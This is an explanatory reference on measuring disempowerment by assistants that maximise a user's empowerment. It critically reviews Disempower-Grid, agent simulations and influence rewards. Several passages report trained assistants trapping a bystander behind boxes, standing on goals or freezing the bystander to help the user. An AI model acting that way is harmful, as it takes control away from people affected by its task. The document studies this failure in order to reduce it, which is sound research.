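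Besides robots that get in the way, the revised paper gives the example of a program that runs a manager's calendar and keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, which makes it harder for colleagues to arrange their own work. The program can cause this without any information about the colleagues' plans.

### Three agents in a small grid

The test environment, Disempower-Grid, contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, along with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal cell. Whoever gets there earns one point, and the goal then reappears in another open cell. The points are independent, so neither person gains merely because the other loses.

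Both people navigate with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. They can plan a route around a box, but they do not learn to anticipate the assistant and cannot ask it to move. Yang and colleagues chose such simple people to isolate the effect of the assistant's learning.

The assistant comes in two forms. An embodied assistant occupies a cell and can push, and in some versions pull, the boxes next to it. A disembodied assistant can move any box from anywhere but cannot block anyone with its own body. An optional extra action freezes the bystander for a few steps.

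The assistant learns by trial and error, and its reward at each step is an estimate of the user's empowerment. Training runs for 1.25 million steps, split into 250 rounds of 100 parallel 50-step episodes. This takes about three minutes on one graphics card, so the researchers could train a new assistant for every layout. With this reward, the assistant does not observe either person's goal.

### Four grids in which the bystander lost control

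The first version tested one hand-made grid for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | It pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, so the bystander could not get out |
| Only push neighbouring boxes | The user gained less, but the bystander lost about as much |
| Move any box, without a body | The bystander lost control although the assistant could not stand in the way |
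| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on |

In each grid, Yang and colleagues tried four objectives, which rewarded different measures of the user's empowerment or choice. The bystander's empowerment fell with all four. They report that the bystander's points could also fall significantly, which is useful evidence because counting points does not depend on how one estimates empowerment.

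The harm in the first grid was unnecessary, because the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. But the assistant's reward was the same whether or not the bystander could leave the hallway, so it had no reason to choose the harmless action or to pull the box back later. Weakening an assistant does not reliably reduce this kind of harm. In the second grid, an assistant that could not pull boxes was less useful to the user and did about the same harm, partly because it could not undo a bad push.

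The researchers then varied the first grid by moving the goal and a key that a person had to collect before entering the goal. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box into the hallway. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harm came from the layout rather than from any conflict between the two people's goals. The evidence supports this for only one floor plan, because the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every variation. An assistant that cannot see the goals would also have little reason to behave differently when the goals move.

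All four grids made disempowerment more likely because each had a narrow hallway that only one person or embodied assistant could use at a time, and the user started trapped in a corner. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck of this kind, but not necessarily a trapped user.

### Adding up a loss over an episode

The revised paper defines disempowerment over a whole episode, because an assistant changes where people go as well as what they can do once they are there. If S_t is the state at step t, the bystander's total is

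J_B(π) = average of Σ γᵗ · E_B(S_t; π),

where π is the assistant's policy, E_B is the bystander's effective empowerment and γ is a discount that makes later steps count slightly less. In the experiments γ is 0.99, so the last of 50 steps counts about 61% as much as the first. The disempowerment that the assistant causes is

D = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π),

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The reference π_ref is an assistant that picks its actions at random in the same grid, with the same user and bystander.

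In the storeroom corridor, a box two cells away lowered the bystander's empowerment from 2 bits to 1. If the box arrives after ten steps of a 50-step episode and the reference never moves it there, D is 40 bits without discounting. Because D is a sum, losing 1 bit for four steps counts the same as losing 0.1 bits for forty steps, though only the first might stop someone from leaving a room.

### What the theorem proves

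Yang and colleagues also state conditions under which D must be positive. They call an assistant's action a *local tradeoff* if it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, both compared with the reference assistant. Let V_B(s; π) be the total empowerment the bystander can expect from state s onwards, and let Q_B(s, a; π) be the same total if the assistant first takes action a. The bystander's loss from action a is then

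ℓ_B(s, a) = V_B(s; π_ref) − Q_B(s, a; π).

The next quantity, η, is the extra probability with which the trained assistant takes such actions, compared with the reference, added up over the states it visits. The theorem states that if any offsetting gains for the bystander are at most ε, then

η · δ_B > ε implies D > 0.

The proof mostly rearranges terms. It splits D into the loss from the extra tradeoff actions minus a remainder, which contains every other difference between the two assistants. If the loss is larger than the remainder, D is positive. Using the theorem on a real assistant would require an upper bound on the remainder, and the obvious way to find the remainder is to calculate D first.

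The definition of the loss also causes double counting. For example, an assistant may choose ten times in a row whether to hold a door open or shut for the next step. The bystander has 1 bit of empowerment while the door is open and none while it is shut. The reference always leaves it open, and the trained assistant always shuts it, which helps the user. Without discounting, the ten 1-bit losses add up to a D of 10 bits.

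At the first decision, however, ℓ_B compares ten steps with the door open to ten steps with it shut, a loss of 10 bits. The loss is 9 bits at the second decision, 8 at the third, and so on down to 1. These losses add up to 55 bits, because the bit lost at the last step appears in all ten. If we set δ_B at 5 bits, the first six decisions qualify as tradeoffs, and η · δ_B is 30 bits, three times the real loss.

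The error can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the trained assistant also gives the bystander a separate 20-bit benefit that ends before the first decision about the door. The bystander is now 10 bits better off than with the reference. But 30 is greater than 20, so the theorem would predict a loss if ε meant the largest gain that the bystander really receives, as the main text of the paper suggests. The proof avoids the contradiction only because its remainder also includes any correction needed to make the sum correct. Here the six qualifying losses total 45 bits, so the remainder must be 55 bits, of which 20 are a benefit to the bystander and 35 cancel the double counting.

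Reinforcement learning has a standard formula that counts each loss once. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and describes it as a sum of one policy's advantages over the states that another policy visits. In this setting it gives

D = average of Σ γᵗ · [V_B(S_t; π_ref) − Q_B(S_t, A_t; π_ref)],

where the average runs over the states and actions of the trained assistant. Both terms in the brackets now use the reference policy, as they do in the version of the formula in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). Each bracket measures what one departure from the reference would cost if the assistant went back to the reference immediately afterwards. Shutting the door once costs 1 bit, and ten such costs make 10.

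The formula assumes that a state has the same score whichever assistant is present. Under the formal definition, the score depends on the assistant because E_B depends on π, so the formula must also include the difference between the two scores at each state the trained assistant visits.

Yang and colleagues present bottlenecks as a special case. An action closes a bottleneck if it leaves the bystander with fewer reachable states and less long-run empowerment than an alternative action that keeps the passage open. They argue that such an action is a local tradeoff whenever it also helps the user. But they compare closing the passage with keeping it open on the assumption that the trained assistant acts afterwards in both cases, whereas the definition of a tradeoff compares the trained assistant with the reference. The argument fails if, for example, the reference would also have closed the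 passage. A further assumption about the reference would fix this.

The word "tradeoff" can also mislead, because a large η does not show that the two people's interests conflict. The push in the first hand-made grid would count as a tradeoff if the user did better than with a random assistant and the bystander did worse, even though another action would have helped the user just as much without making the bystander worse off.

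### What the researchers' calculation leaves out

The program that estimates empowerment does not follow the formal definition. For the bystander in a given state, it works as follows:

1. The bystander takes one chosen action, while the user and the assistant act at random.
2. Everyone acts at random for the rest of the horizon, which is three steps in all.
3. The program records the bystander's final position.
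4. After many runs for each possible first action, it calculates the mutual information between first action and final position, treating all first actions as equally likely.

| | Formal definition | Published calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions whose influence counts | The bystander's whole sequence | The bystander's first action |
| Behaviour of the two people | Goal-directed | Random |
| Behaviour of the assistant within the horizon | Its own policy | Random |
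| Outcome | State of the whole grid | The bystander's position |

The most important assumption here is that the assistant acts randomly, so a trained assistant can affect the score only through the states it brings about. A box in a hallway lowers the bystander's score because the box is still there when the calculation begins. But if an assistant stands in a doorway all day and two of its five actions would take it out of the doorway, the calculation gives it a 40% chance of leaving at the first step, even if the trained assistant never leaves.

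The published calculation does not detect interference that leaves no trace in the state. In the earlier gate example, a robot that reversed half of the bystander's settings at random took away all their control, although the gate was open and shut as often as before. The calculation would replace both that robot and the reference robot with ones that act at random. As long as the two original robots produced the same mixture of open and shut gates, D would be zero. Yang and colleagues use this kind of loss to argue that empowerment improves on measures of reachable states, but the calculation behind their results lacks the advantage that their definition has.

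The other simplifications change the size of the numbers. The table shows the results of three methods for the corridor from the beginning of this reference, with the bystander at the closed end, three steps remaining and nobody else moving the box.

| Method | No box (bits) | Box two cells away (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice of the whole sequence | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random sequence, all three actions count | 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
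| Random sequence, only the first action counts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The last method still detects the box, and its value falls the most in proportion to its starting value. But two random steps hide most of the effect of the first step, so the method gives far fewer bits than the bystander could control by planning ahead. Its figures are therefore better for ranking states than for judging how much control a person has.

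The method by Myers and colleagues also counts only the person's current action. But it uses the person's and the assistant's actual behaviour for the steps that follow, so it includes the assistant's later actions.

Recording only position leaves out control over objects, such as a bystander's ability to push a box, pick up a key or open a door for someone else. It also gives every cell equal weight. If an assistant stands on the bystander's goal, the bystander can no longer score there, but the calculation counts this as the loss of one cell among several, and only when the bystander is within three steps of the goal.

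The grids are small enough for a more faithful calculation. A bystander with five actions has only 125 three-step sequences, so a program could try them all while the trained assistant follows its own policy. It could then use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best distribution over sequences. Using this method in the assistant's reward would require more computing at every training step, but researchers could train with the fast estimate and use the slower one to evaluate the result.

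### Random behaviour does not give a lower bound

The first version of the paper defended assuming random behaviour on the grounds that it gives a lower bound on effective empowerment, so the person's real figure could only be higher. This is wrong for people who know where they are going. By the limit that Ellis and colleagues used for their coding assistant, a fully predictable action carries 0 bits, so the bystander in the corridor who always steps forward has an effective empowerment of 0. The calculation above, which assumes random behaviour, gives 0.09.

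Random behaviour gives a lower bound on empowerment as originally defined, so the first version's claim would be correct if it referred to that quantity for the same actions and outcomes.

The difference matters in Disempower-Grid because both people follow shortest paths. If the path planner settles ties in a fixed way and the state includes the goal, as it does in the formal definition, each person's next action is certain. Their current action then carries 0 bits with either the trained assistant or the reference, so by this measure a bystander behind a box would have lost nothing. Leaving the goal out of the state would restore some uncertainty, but the result would then depend on how likely each goal was. The experiment can therefore detect a loss only because it assumes random actions.

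The formal definition has a second problem when bystanders react to the assistant. It uses the mutual information between a whole sequence of actions and the final state, but a bystander may choose later actions in response to the assistant's. Suppose a path forks into two branches that both lead to the bystander's goal. A random assistant blocks one branch with a box, choosing either with equal probability, and the bystander takes the other. The bystander's actions match their final position perfectly, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a trained assistant always blocks the left branch, the bystander always goes right and the mutual information is 0 bits. D is therefore 1 bit, although in both cases exactly one branch was open and the bystander reached the goal.

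Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a way to separate the two directions of influence. If A is the sequence of actions and O the sequence of observations, then

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A).

The first term on the right is the *directed information* from actions to observations, which the paper uses to define empowerment when an agent can react. The second is the influence of past observations on the agent's actions, which Abel and colleagues call the agent's *plasticity*. They show that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. If the bystander at the fork sees where the box is before choosing a branch, the whole bit is plasticity, meaning that the assistant influenced the bystander. The directed information from the bystander's actions is zero with either assistant.

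The published calculation avoids this mistake because the program sets the bystander's first action independently of what the assistant does. Apart from error due to the limited number of runs, a positive figure can then come only from the effect of that action. The calculation is therefore causally sounder than the formula it is meant to estimate, but it omits the assistant's continuing behaviour, which the formula includes. Directed information, calculated with the trained assistant's real policy, would have both advantages. The bystander would still need some freedom to choose, because this definition also assigns no influence to a bystander with a fixed plan.

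### Four hundred generated layouts

The first version relied on hand-made grids, so it did not show how often disempowerment would occur elsewhere. For the revised version, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that generated 400 layouts of 5 × 5 cells. They varied the assistant's abilities and objective, and found disempowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination.

The researchers describe four ways in which the bystander lost control:

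- The assistant stood on a goal cell, so the bystander could not enter it.
- The assistant narrowed a passage, usually a matter of where it left a box or its own body.
- The assistant left the bystander trapped.
- The assistant froze the bystander.

The measure captures some of these cases better than others. A box in a passage stays where it is, so the measure captures its effect in full. An assistant on a goal cell may be about to leave or may stay for the rest of the episode, but the score is the same either way. When the bystander was already shut in, leaving them there counts as a loss only because the trained assistant is compared with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. A comparison with an assistant that did nothing would show no loss.

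The layouts were not a random sample of possible rooms. The program first places walls at random, then looks for a cell with few open neighbours, where boxes could trap the user. It puts the user there and places boxes around them. It then finds the bystander's shortest path to their goal and places any remaining boxes away from that path. If the bystander cannot reach the goal, the program rejects the layout.

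Every assistant therefore starts with a strong reason to move boxes, and the bystander starts with a clear route that a moved box could block. The room has only 25 cells to hold the people, walls, boxes and perhaps an assistant, so there are few places to put a box where it will not be in somebody's way. The assistant might cause less harm in a larger room, or one where the user needed no rescue, but it might cause more if boxes already stood near the bystander's route. The rates apply to small, crowded rooms in which one person is stuck and another is not.

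A rate also counts slight and severe losses alike, because the formal definition treats any positive D as disempowerment. If the researchers applied that definition without a margin, an assistant that affected the bystander only by accident would disempower them in about half of all layouts. A rate of 96% is far above that, but a rate of 27% would mean that the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in almost three quarters of the layouts. The average D for each combination would be a better measure of how much control a bystander loses under an objective.

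### Why freezing produced both the highest and the lowest rate

The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The rate was 96% of layouts when the assistant's objective was one called goal inference, and 27% when it was the user's empowerment.

Despite its name, the first of these assistants could observe the user's goal and did not have to infer it. Its high rate therefore did not come from wrong guesses, which were the main weakness of goal inference in *AvE*. Its objective was to make the user likely to reach the goal, and that objective took no account of the effects on anyone else.

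Such an assistant can benefit from freezing a bystander in many situations. The user may need ten or twenty steps to reach the goal, and a bystander anywhere along the way could delay them. Freezing the bystander before they enter the user's path doesn't reduce the assistant's reward. A disembodied assistant that has already cleared the boxes also has little else to do.

The user's empowerment gives the assistant a weaker and less consistent reason to freeze the bystander, because the effect of freezing depends on where the two people are standing. Empowerment is calculated over only three steps, so a distant bystander has no effect on it. A nearby bystander who moves about makes the result of the user's steps less predictable, and freezing them would remove that uncertainty. But a bystander frozen right beside the user blocks a cell until the freeze ends, which can leave the user with fewer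 cells to reach.

The reference policy probably lowers the 27% figure as well. An assistant that picks its actions at random will also freeze the bystander at random. If freezing were one of ten actions and lasted four steps, as in the first version, the bystander would be frozen at any given moment with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

A frozen bystander's first action has no effect, so the published calculation should give them 0 bits of empowerment while they are frozen. A trained assistant that never froze anyone could then reduce the bystander's empowerment by up to a third in other ways and still not count as disempowering them. The number of actions in this example is made up, but the problem exists whenever the reference can also freeze people.

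These explanations fit the first version's finding that an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander. That result shows that the incentive can exist, but it came from a single grid, in which the user's empowerment rose as the assistant used the freeze more often. The lower rate in the revised version suggests that the incentive is absent or weak in most generated layouts, where the bystander may be further away or more useful to the user if left free to move. The 27% also includes every other way of losing control, so it does not mean that the assistant relied on freezing in that many layouts.

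Yang and colleagues conclude from the rates that a more capable assistant is not always worse for bystanders, and that a suitable objective could let it help the user while harming others less. The comparison between abilities is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because giving the trained assistant a new ability also gives it to the random reference. A lower rate can therefore mean either that the trained assistant became more careful or that the reference became more harmful. One could check which by using the same reference for every set of abilities, such as an assistant that does nothing.

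The comparison between objectives does not have this problem, because both freezing assistants are compared with the same random reference on the same layouts. In this case, the assistant that knew the user's goal disempowered the bystander more than three times as often as the one that tried to keep the user's options open, although the first version warned against assuming that an objective without a goal is inherently safer.

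## When every agent seeks control for itself

In the grids by Yang and colleagues, only the assistant had an empowerment reward, while the two people walked to their goals. Shah and colleagues studied groups in which every agent maximises its own empowerment and has no other task. They simulated two connected pendulums and a flock of 125 moving agents. Some agents ended up restricting others, although no agent's objective referred to other agents.

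### Other agents as noise

The method uses the *interference channel*, a model from communication theory in which several senders transmit at once and each receiver picks up its own sender's signal mixed with all the others. In the version by Shah and colleagues, an agent's actions are the transmitted signal, its own future state is the received signal, and the other agents' actions are noise.

If agent n controls a single quantity, such as an angle, its empowerment is

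E_n = ½ log₂(1 + S_n / (N_n + I_n)),

where S_n is the power of its own signal, N_n is the noise in its sensor and I_n is the interference from all the other agents. Power here means the average squared size of an effect. Each agent has a fixed budget of it, because an agent with unlimited actions would have unlimited capacity.

Suppose an agent has a signal power of 4 and a sensor noise power of 1. On its own, it has ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits of control. If a neighbour adds interference of power 3, this falls to ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The agent's actions still move the angle as far as before, but it is now harder to infer from the angle what the agent did.

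The full version replaces these numbers with matrices so it can handle long sequences of actions and several quantities at once. Shah and colleagues fill in the matrices by calculating how a small push by each agent would change every agent's later state if no agent did anything else.

Each agent's best way of acting depends on the interference it receives, which depends on how the others act. *Iterative water-filling* solves this problem. Each agent in turn treats the others' behaviour as fixed and divides its power among the directions in which it can act, putting the most where there is least noise. The agents repeat this until their allocations stop changing.

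Suppose agents A and B can each move east–west and north–south, and each has 4 units of power. A's sensor has a noise of 1 for east–west and 3 for north–south, and B's has the reverse. Each unit of power one agent uses in a direction adds half a unit of noise for the other agent in that direction.

| Stage | A, east–west | A, north–south | B, east–west | B, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
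| After one round | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| After two rounds | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 3.88 |
| Limit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each agent's empowerment rises from 0.79 to 1.16 bits, because the two end up acting in different directions. They do this without communicating.

The end point is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Both agents might do better under an agreement. Suppose two agents can each act in only one direction, with a signal power of 4 and a sensor noise of 1, and each causes the other an interference of 3. At the equilibrium, both always use full power and have 0.5 bits each. If they took turns, each would have 1.16 bits half the time, or 0.58 on average. But if one ignored the schedule and always used full power, it would average 0.83 bits and the other 0.25.

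These allocations are hypothetical and serve only to score a state. An agent chooses the real action that leads to the highest-scoring state, assuming that all the other agents do nothing at that moment.

The score therefore depends on what the other agents could do, not on what they actually do. A strong neighbour that never acts causes as much interference as an active one in the same position. The definition of disempowerment requires comparing two behaviours of that neighbour with the state held fixed, and under this score the difference would always be zero. The score can show a loss only after the neighbour's behaviour has changed the state.

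### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

In the first simulation, each agent turns its own pendulum with a motor at the hinge and perceives only that pendulum's angle. An elastic tendon connects the tips of the pendulums. The horizon is 1.3 seconds.

A small push changes a pendulum's later angle much more near the top, where it can fall to either side, than near the bottom, where gravity largely undoes the push. An agent that maximises its own empowerment therefore has a reason to swing its pendulum up and keep it there.

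Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of each motor. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the top and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. Two agents of similar strength could reach the top together. Neither agent reached the top with a torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

In the shared outcome, which Shah and colleagues call cooperation, both agents had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent in an unequal pair. This cooperation depends on the balance of strength between the agents, because neither gave any weight to the other's control.

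The hostile game character's objective put a negative weight on the player's empowerment. The stronger pendulum's objective has no such term, yet it still restricts its neighbour, so an agent can disempower another just by pursuing its own control. The simulations do not separate the effect of the stronger agent's behaviour from that of its physical presence, because even a passive pendulum at the other end of the tendon is a load to drag along. Running the same pairs with the stronger motor switched off would provide a baseline.

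A predictable neighbour, such as a pendulum that stays at the top, can also reduce another agent's control, but the score registers this only if the neighbour changes what the other agent's actions can achieve. If the pendulum's steady pull shifts all of the weaker agent's possible outcomes by the same amount, the weaker agent's empowerment does not change. If the pull also tightens the tendon, so that the same torque moves the weaker pendulum only half as far, the signal power falls from 4 to 1 and empowerment falls from 1.16 to 0.5 bits, the same as with an interference of 3.

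Shah and colleagues recalculate these effects as the pendulums move, so they count a tendon that is currently tight. But the calculation leaves out the actions that the stronger agent's policy will produce over the next 1.3 seconds, so the score does not yet show whether that agent is about to counter every move the weaker one makes. For much the same reason, Yang and colleagues' calculation misses an assistant that will keep standing in a doorway.

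In a second set of simulations, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then reached the top over a much wider range of torques than when both agents were selfish. A stronger helper widened the range further. A strong neighbour could therefore hinder or help, depending on whose empowerment it maximised.

### A flock that splits in two

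The 125 agents in the second simulation move at constant speed across a flat area whose opposite edges connect. A built-in rule, from a standard model of flocking published by Vicsek and colleagues in 1995, turns each agent towards the heading of its neighbours. The agents can also steer, and each perceives only its own heading.

When the agents did not steer, the flock soon moved in a single direction and average empowerment fell steadily. In an aligned flock, the neighbours pull back any agent that turns away, so steering has little lasting effect.

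When every agent maximised its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues measured alignment with an *order parameter*, which is 1 if all agents have the same heading and 0 if their headings cancel out. It approached 1 without steering and stayed near 0 with it. The headings clustered around two opposite directions, which distinguishes this result from complete disorder, where the order parameter would also be near 0.

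The reason may be similar to why the pendulums go to the top. If an agent is heading in the directly opposite direction to its neighbours, the alignment rule can turn it either way, so a small steering movement grows instead of dying out.

In a version with 100 agents, one leader maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the flock while the others lined up with one another. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group sacrificing its own freedom of direction. In the flock that did not steer, alignment had accompanied falling empowerment, so the helpers probably gave up some of their own control to increase the leader's.

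The result also depends on what the agents perceive. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one that Charlesworth and Turner simulated in 2019. The agents in the 2019 flock could see their neighbours and tried to keep as many different future views as possible available to them. They stayed together and flew in the same direction.

*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) reported a similar result with 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Each agent perceived only the number of agents in the 7 × 7 square around it and moved to where its empowerment was highest. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of other agents, but no structure lasted for the whole simulation. As with the pedestrian grids, an agent far from all others has no empowerment with this sensor.

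In another experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues let agents move at random and varied how many there were. Average empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents had little to perceive when there were too few of them and could not move when there were too many. Adding agents can therefore raise or lower average empowerment, depending on how crowded the environment already is.

### Unpredictable neighbours and predictable rivals

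One agent can reduce another's control by making outcomes uncertain or by removing them. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, a 2013 paper by Salge, Glackin and Polani, examined uncertainty. An agent moved towards a second one and could turn by up to 45 degrees at each of four steps. Five possible turns per step gave it 5⁴ = 625 sequences, each simulated ten times. The second agent turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first could foresee, or stayed in place.

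The first agent lost a lot of empowerment when it might collide with the random agent, and much less when the other agent was predictable or fixed. The researchers then ran it from many starting points, letting it choose the moves that maximised its empowerment. It hit the random agent in only three runs but the predictable one in most.

Collisions in this simulation did no damage and only changed the agents' courses. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent would avoid every collision if collisions could break its motors. When collisions do no damage, a robot that maximises its own control keeps away from people only because it cannot predict them, so it has no reason to step aside for someone who walks steadily in a straight line.

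How well the agent's own model predicts the other agent matters here, not how regular that agent's behavior really is. Salge and colleagues suggest that a robot that understood how a particular person moves could work closer to them with less risk. They also expect the time horizon to matter, because avoiding an unfamiliar person preserves the robot's control for now, but interacting with them could make them easier to predict and so increase its control later.

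Even perfectly predictable rivals for a scarce resource can put some outcomes out of an agent's reach. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three agents that shared a store of at most 12 units of food. Each meal used 2 units, and each agent had to eat at least every second round to survive. Each agent perceived only the store and its own condition.

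Each agent maximised its own empowerment and started with a fixed assumption, either that the other two were greedy and ate every round, or that they were frugal and ate with a probability of one half. The table gives the highest empowerment, in bits, that an agent could have in any state. A scarcity of 0.75 means that the food supply was a quarter of what three greedy agents would eat in eight rounds.

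| Scarcity | Rounds ahead | Expects greedy rivals | Expects frugal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.32 | 2.14 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0 | 0.64 |

When food was plentiful, agents had more control if they expected greedy rivals, because greedy rivals were predictable and frugal rivals' coin tosses added noise. When food was very scarce, greedy rivals were just as predictable but would soon have eaten everything. The calculation could account for this loss because the model included the store of food.

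The assumption also affected how well the agents survived. An agent that expected greedy rivals sometimes calculated that all its options led to the same bad end. Those options then had equal scores, so the agent chose at random between eating and starving. A longer horizon could make this worse because the agent would foresee the bad end sooner.

Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations. The two assumptions led to similar survival rates after all eight rounds. After four rounds, however, many more agents were alive under severe scarcity if they had started by expecting frugal rivals. This expectation made the agents save food themselves, which helped bring about the frugality they expected.

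### Sharing control by taking turns

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) calculates how much two agents could gain by coordinating. One of its examples works like a lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If one person leaves their switch alone, the other has 1 bit of control over the lamp. If both choose at random and neither knows what the other will do, each has 0 bits. If they took turns on a schedule they both knew, each could have 1 bit half the time.

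When both choose at random, the two people together still completely determine whether the lamp is on. Their combined control is therefore 1 bit, although neither has any control individually. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* proposes a combined measure of this kind as a reward for teams because it takes less computation than measuring every pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the team's size. Such a measure might suit a team of robots with one task, but it would not show that someone in a group had lost control.

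Capdepuy and colleagues also calculated the combined control of two agents in a corridor one cell wide. Each can step left, step right or wait, and they cannot share a cell.

| Starting distance | Acting independently (bits) | Coordinating (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| One empty cell between them | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Touching | 2.50 | 2.58 |

The pair loses 0.67 bits when the agents touch, and coordination recovers only 0.08 of that. Most of the loss comes from the lack of space, which agreeing on who moves first can't change. Coordination can matter more in other cases. Capdepuy and colleagues examined about 1.5 million simple two-user channels and found that coordination could at most double the combined capacity.

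### Influence that may help or harm

Researchers have also rewarded agents for their effect on one another. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward of

α × (reward from the game) + β × (influence),

where α and β are weights. To calculate the influence of an action a, an agent compares how another agent responds to a with how it would respond on average if the first agent had acted differently:

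influence = Σ p(b | a) log₂ [p(b | a) / p(b)],

where the sum runs over the other agent's possible actions b. Averaged over many steps, this is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

Suppose one agent moves half the time and stays still half the time. A second agent goes north 90% of the time when the first moves and 10% of the time when it stays still. The first agent's influence on the second is 0.53 bits, whether the second is running away from the first or following it to food.

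The researchers tested the influence reward in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, agents have to clean a river so that apples will grow, and in Harvest they have to avoid using up a shared supply. In both games, groups with the influence reward collected more than groups without it. In one Cleanup game, the influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside its own view.

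Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that this is not a problem when influence works only through messages, because the listener learns from its own game reward and can ignore messages that do not help. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

The correlations come from 100 runs with different settings and random starting points, so conditions that helped agents learn might have raised both their responsiveness and their earnings. The argument also depends on repeated contact, which gives the listener time to discover that a speaker is unreliable. It applies only to influence that the listener can refuse, so it does not cover the corridor example, where the bystander cannot ignore the box.

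Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, used transfer empowerment over the partner's next action instead. Unlike transfer empowerment, social influence depends on how the influencing agent actually behaves. Once an agent has found the best action and always takes it, its social influence is zero, so rewarding influence encourages it to vary its behaviour. Transfer empowerment stays high as long as the partner would react if the agent acted differently.

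They tested both rewards in a task where a speaker knows which landmark is the target and sends symbols to a listener, who has to go there. The simple version has a symbol for every landmark. The challenging version has more landmarks than symbols, so the speaker does better by giving directions. The hard version adds obstacles and hides the landmarks from the listener. The first three rows give the listener's average distance from the target after training, and the last row gives the rate of collisions with obstacles.

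| Result | No extra reward | Social influence | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, simple | 0.221 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| Distance, challenging | 0.440 | 0.949 | 0.460 |
| Distance, hard | 0.520 | 1.076 | 0.440 |
| Obstacle hits, hard | 0.603 | 0.220 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment made the simple task harder to learn but helped in the hard one, where the listener had to keep reacting to new directions. The comparison with social influence is less informative because the training methods differed. The agents with transfer empowerment and those with no extra reward learned with a centralised method, while the agents with social influence learned separately, which may account for some of the difference.

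In the hard task, transfer empowerment gave the speaker nearly perfect control over the listener's movements. That control is useful when the speaker knows the way and both agents share a reward. But van der Heiden and colleagues note that the measure does not distinguish good reactions from bad ones, and they rely on the task reward to select useful ones. The game opponent that healed its trapped player also gained from having someone to influence.

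Influence and harm can differ greatly, as a simple case shows. A robot can lock or unlock a door. A person sees whether the door is locked, then walks through if it is unlocked or sits down if it is locked. The table gives the values for one step, in bits.

| Robot's behaviour | Social influence | Transfer empowerment | Person's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the door unlocked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
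| Locks it half the time, at random | 1 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Always locks it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Social influence is the same for the robot that never locks the door and the one that always does. Transfer empowerment is the same for all three robots, because each could change what the person does. Limiting either quantity would therefore not reliably protect the person. A robot penalized for social influence could avoid the penalty by always keeping the door locked, and a robot penalized for transfer empowerment would have no reason to prefer any of the three behaviours over the others.

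## Making an agent count other people's control

Penalising a robot's influence does not tell it which effects on a person to avoid. A more direct approach is to put the person's own control into the robot's objective. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version in Disempower-Grid, their test environment with a user, a bystander and an assistant. They rewarded the assistant for *joint empowerment*,

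J_U(π) + J_B(π),

which is the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment, each added up over the episode, with equal weights.

### What happened when the assistant served both people

An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 variations of one floor plan. In 52% of those variations, an assistant trained on joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the other 48% it made no significant difference. The bystander earned more points with this assistant than with the first, and the user earned fewer.

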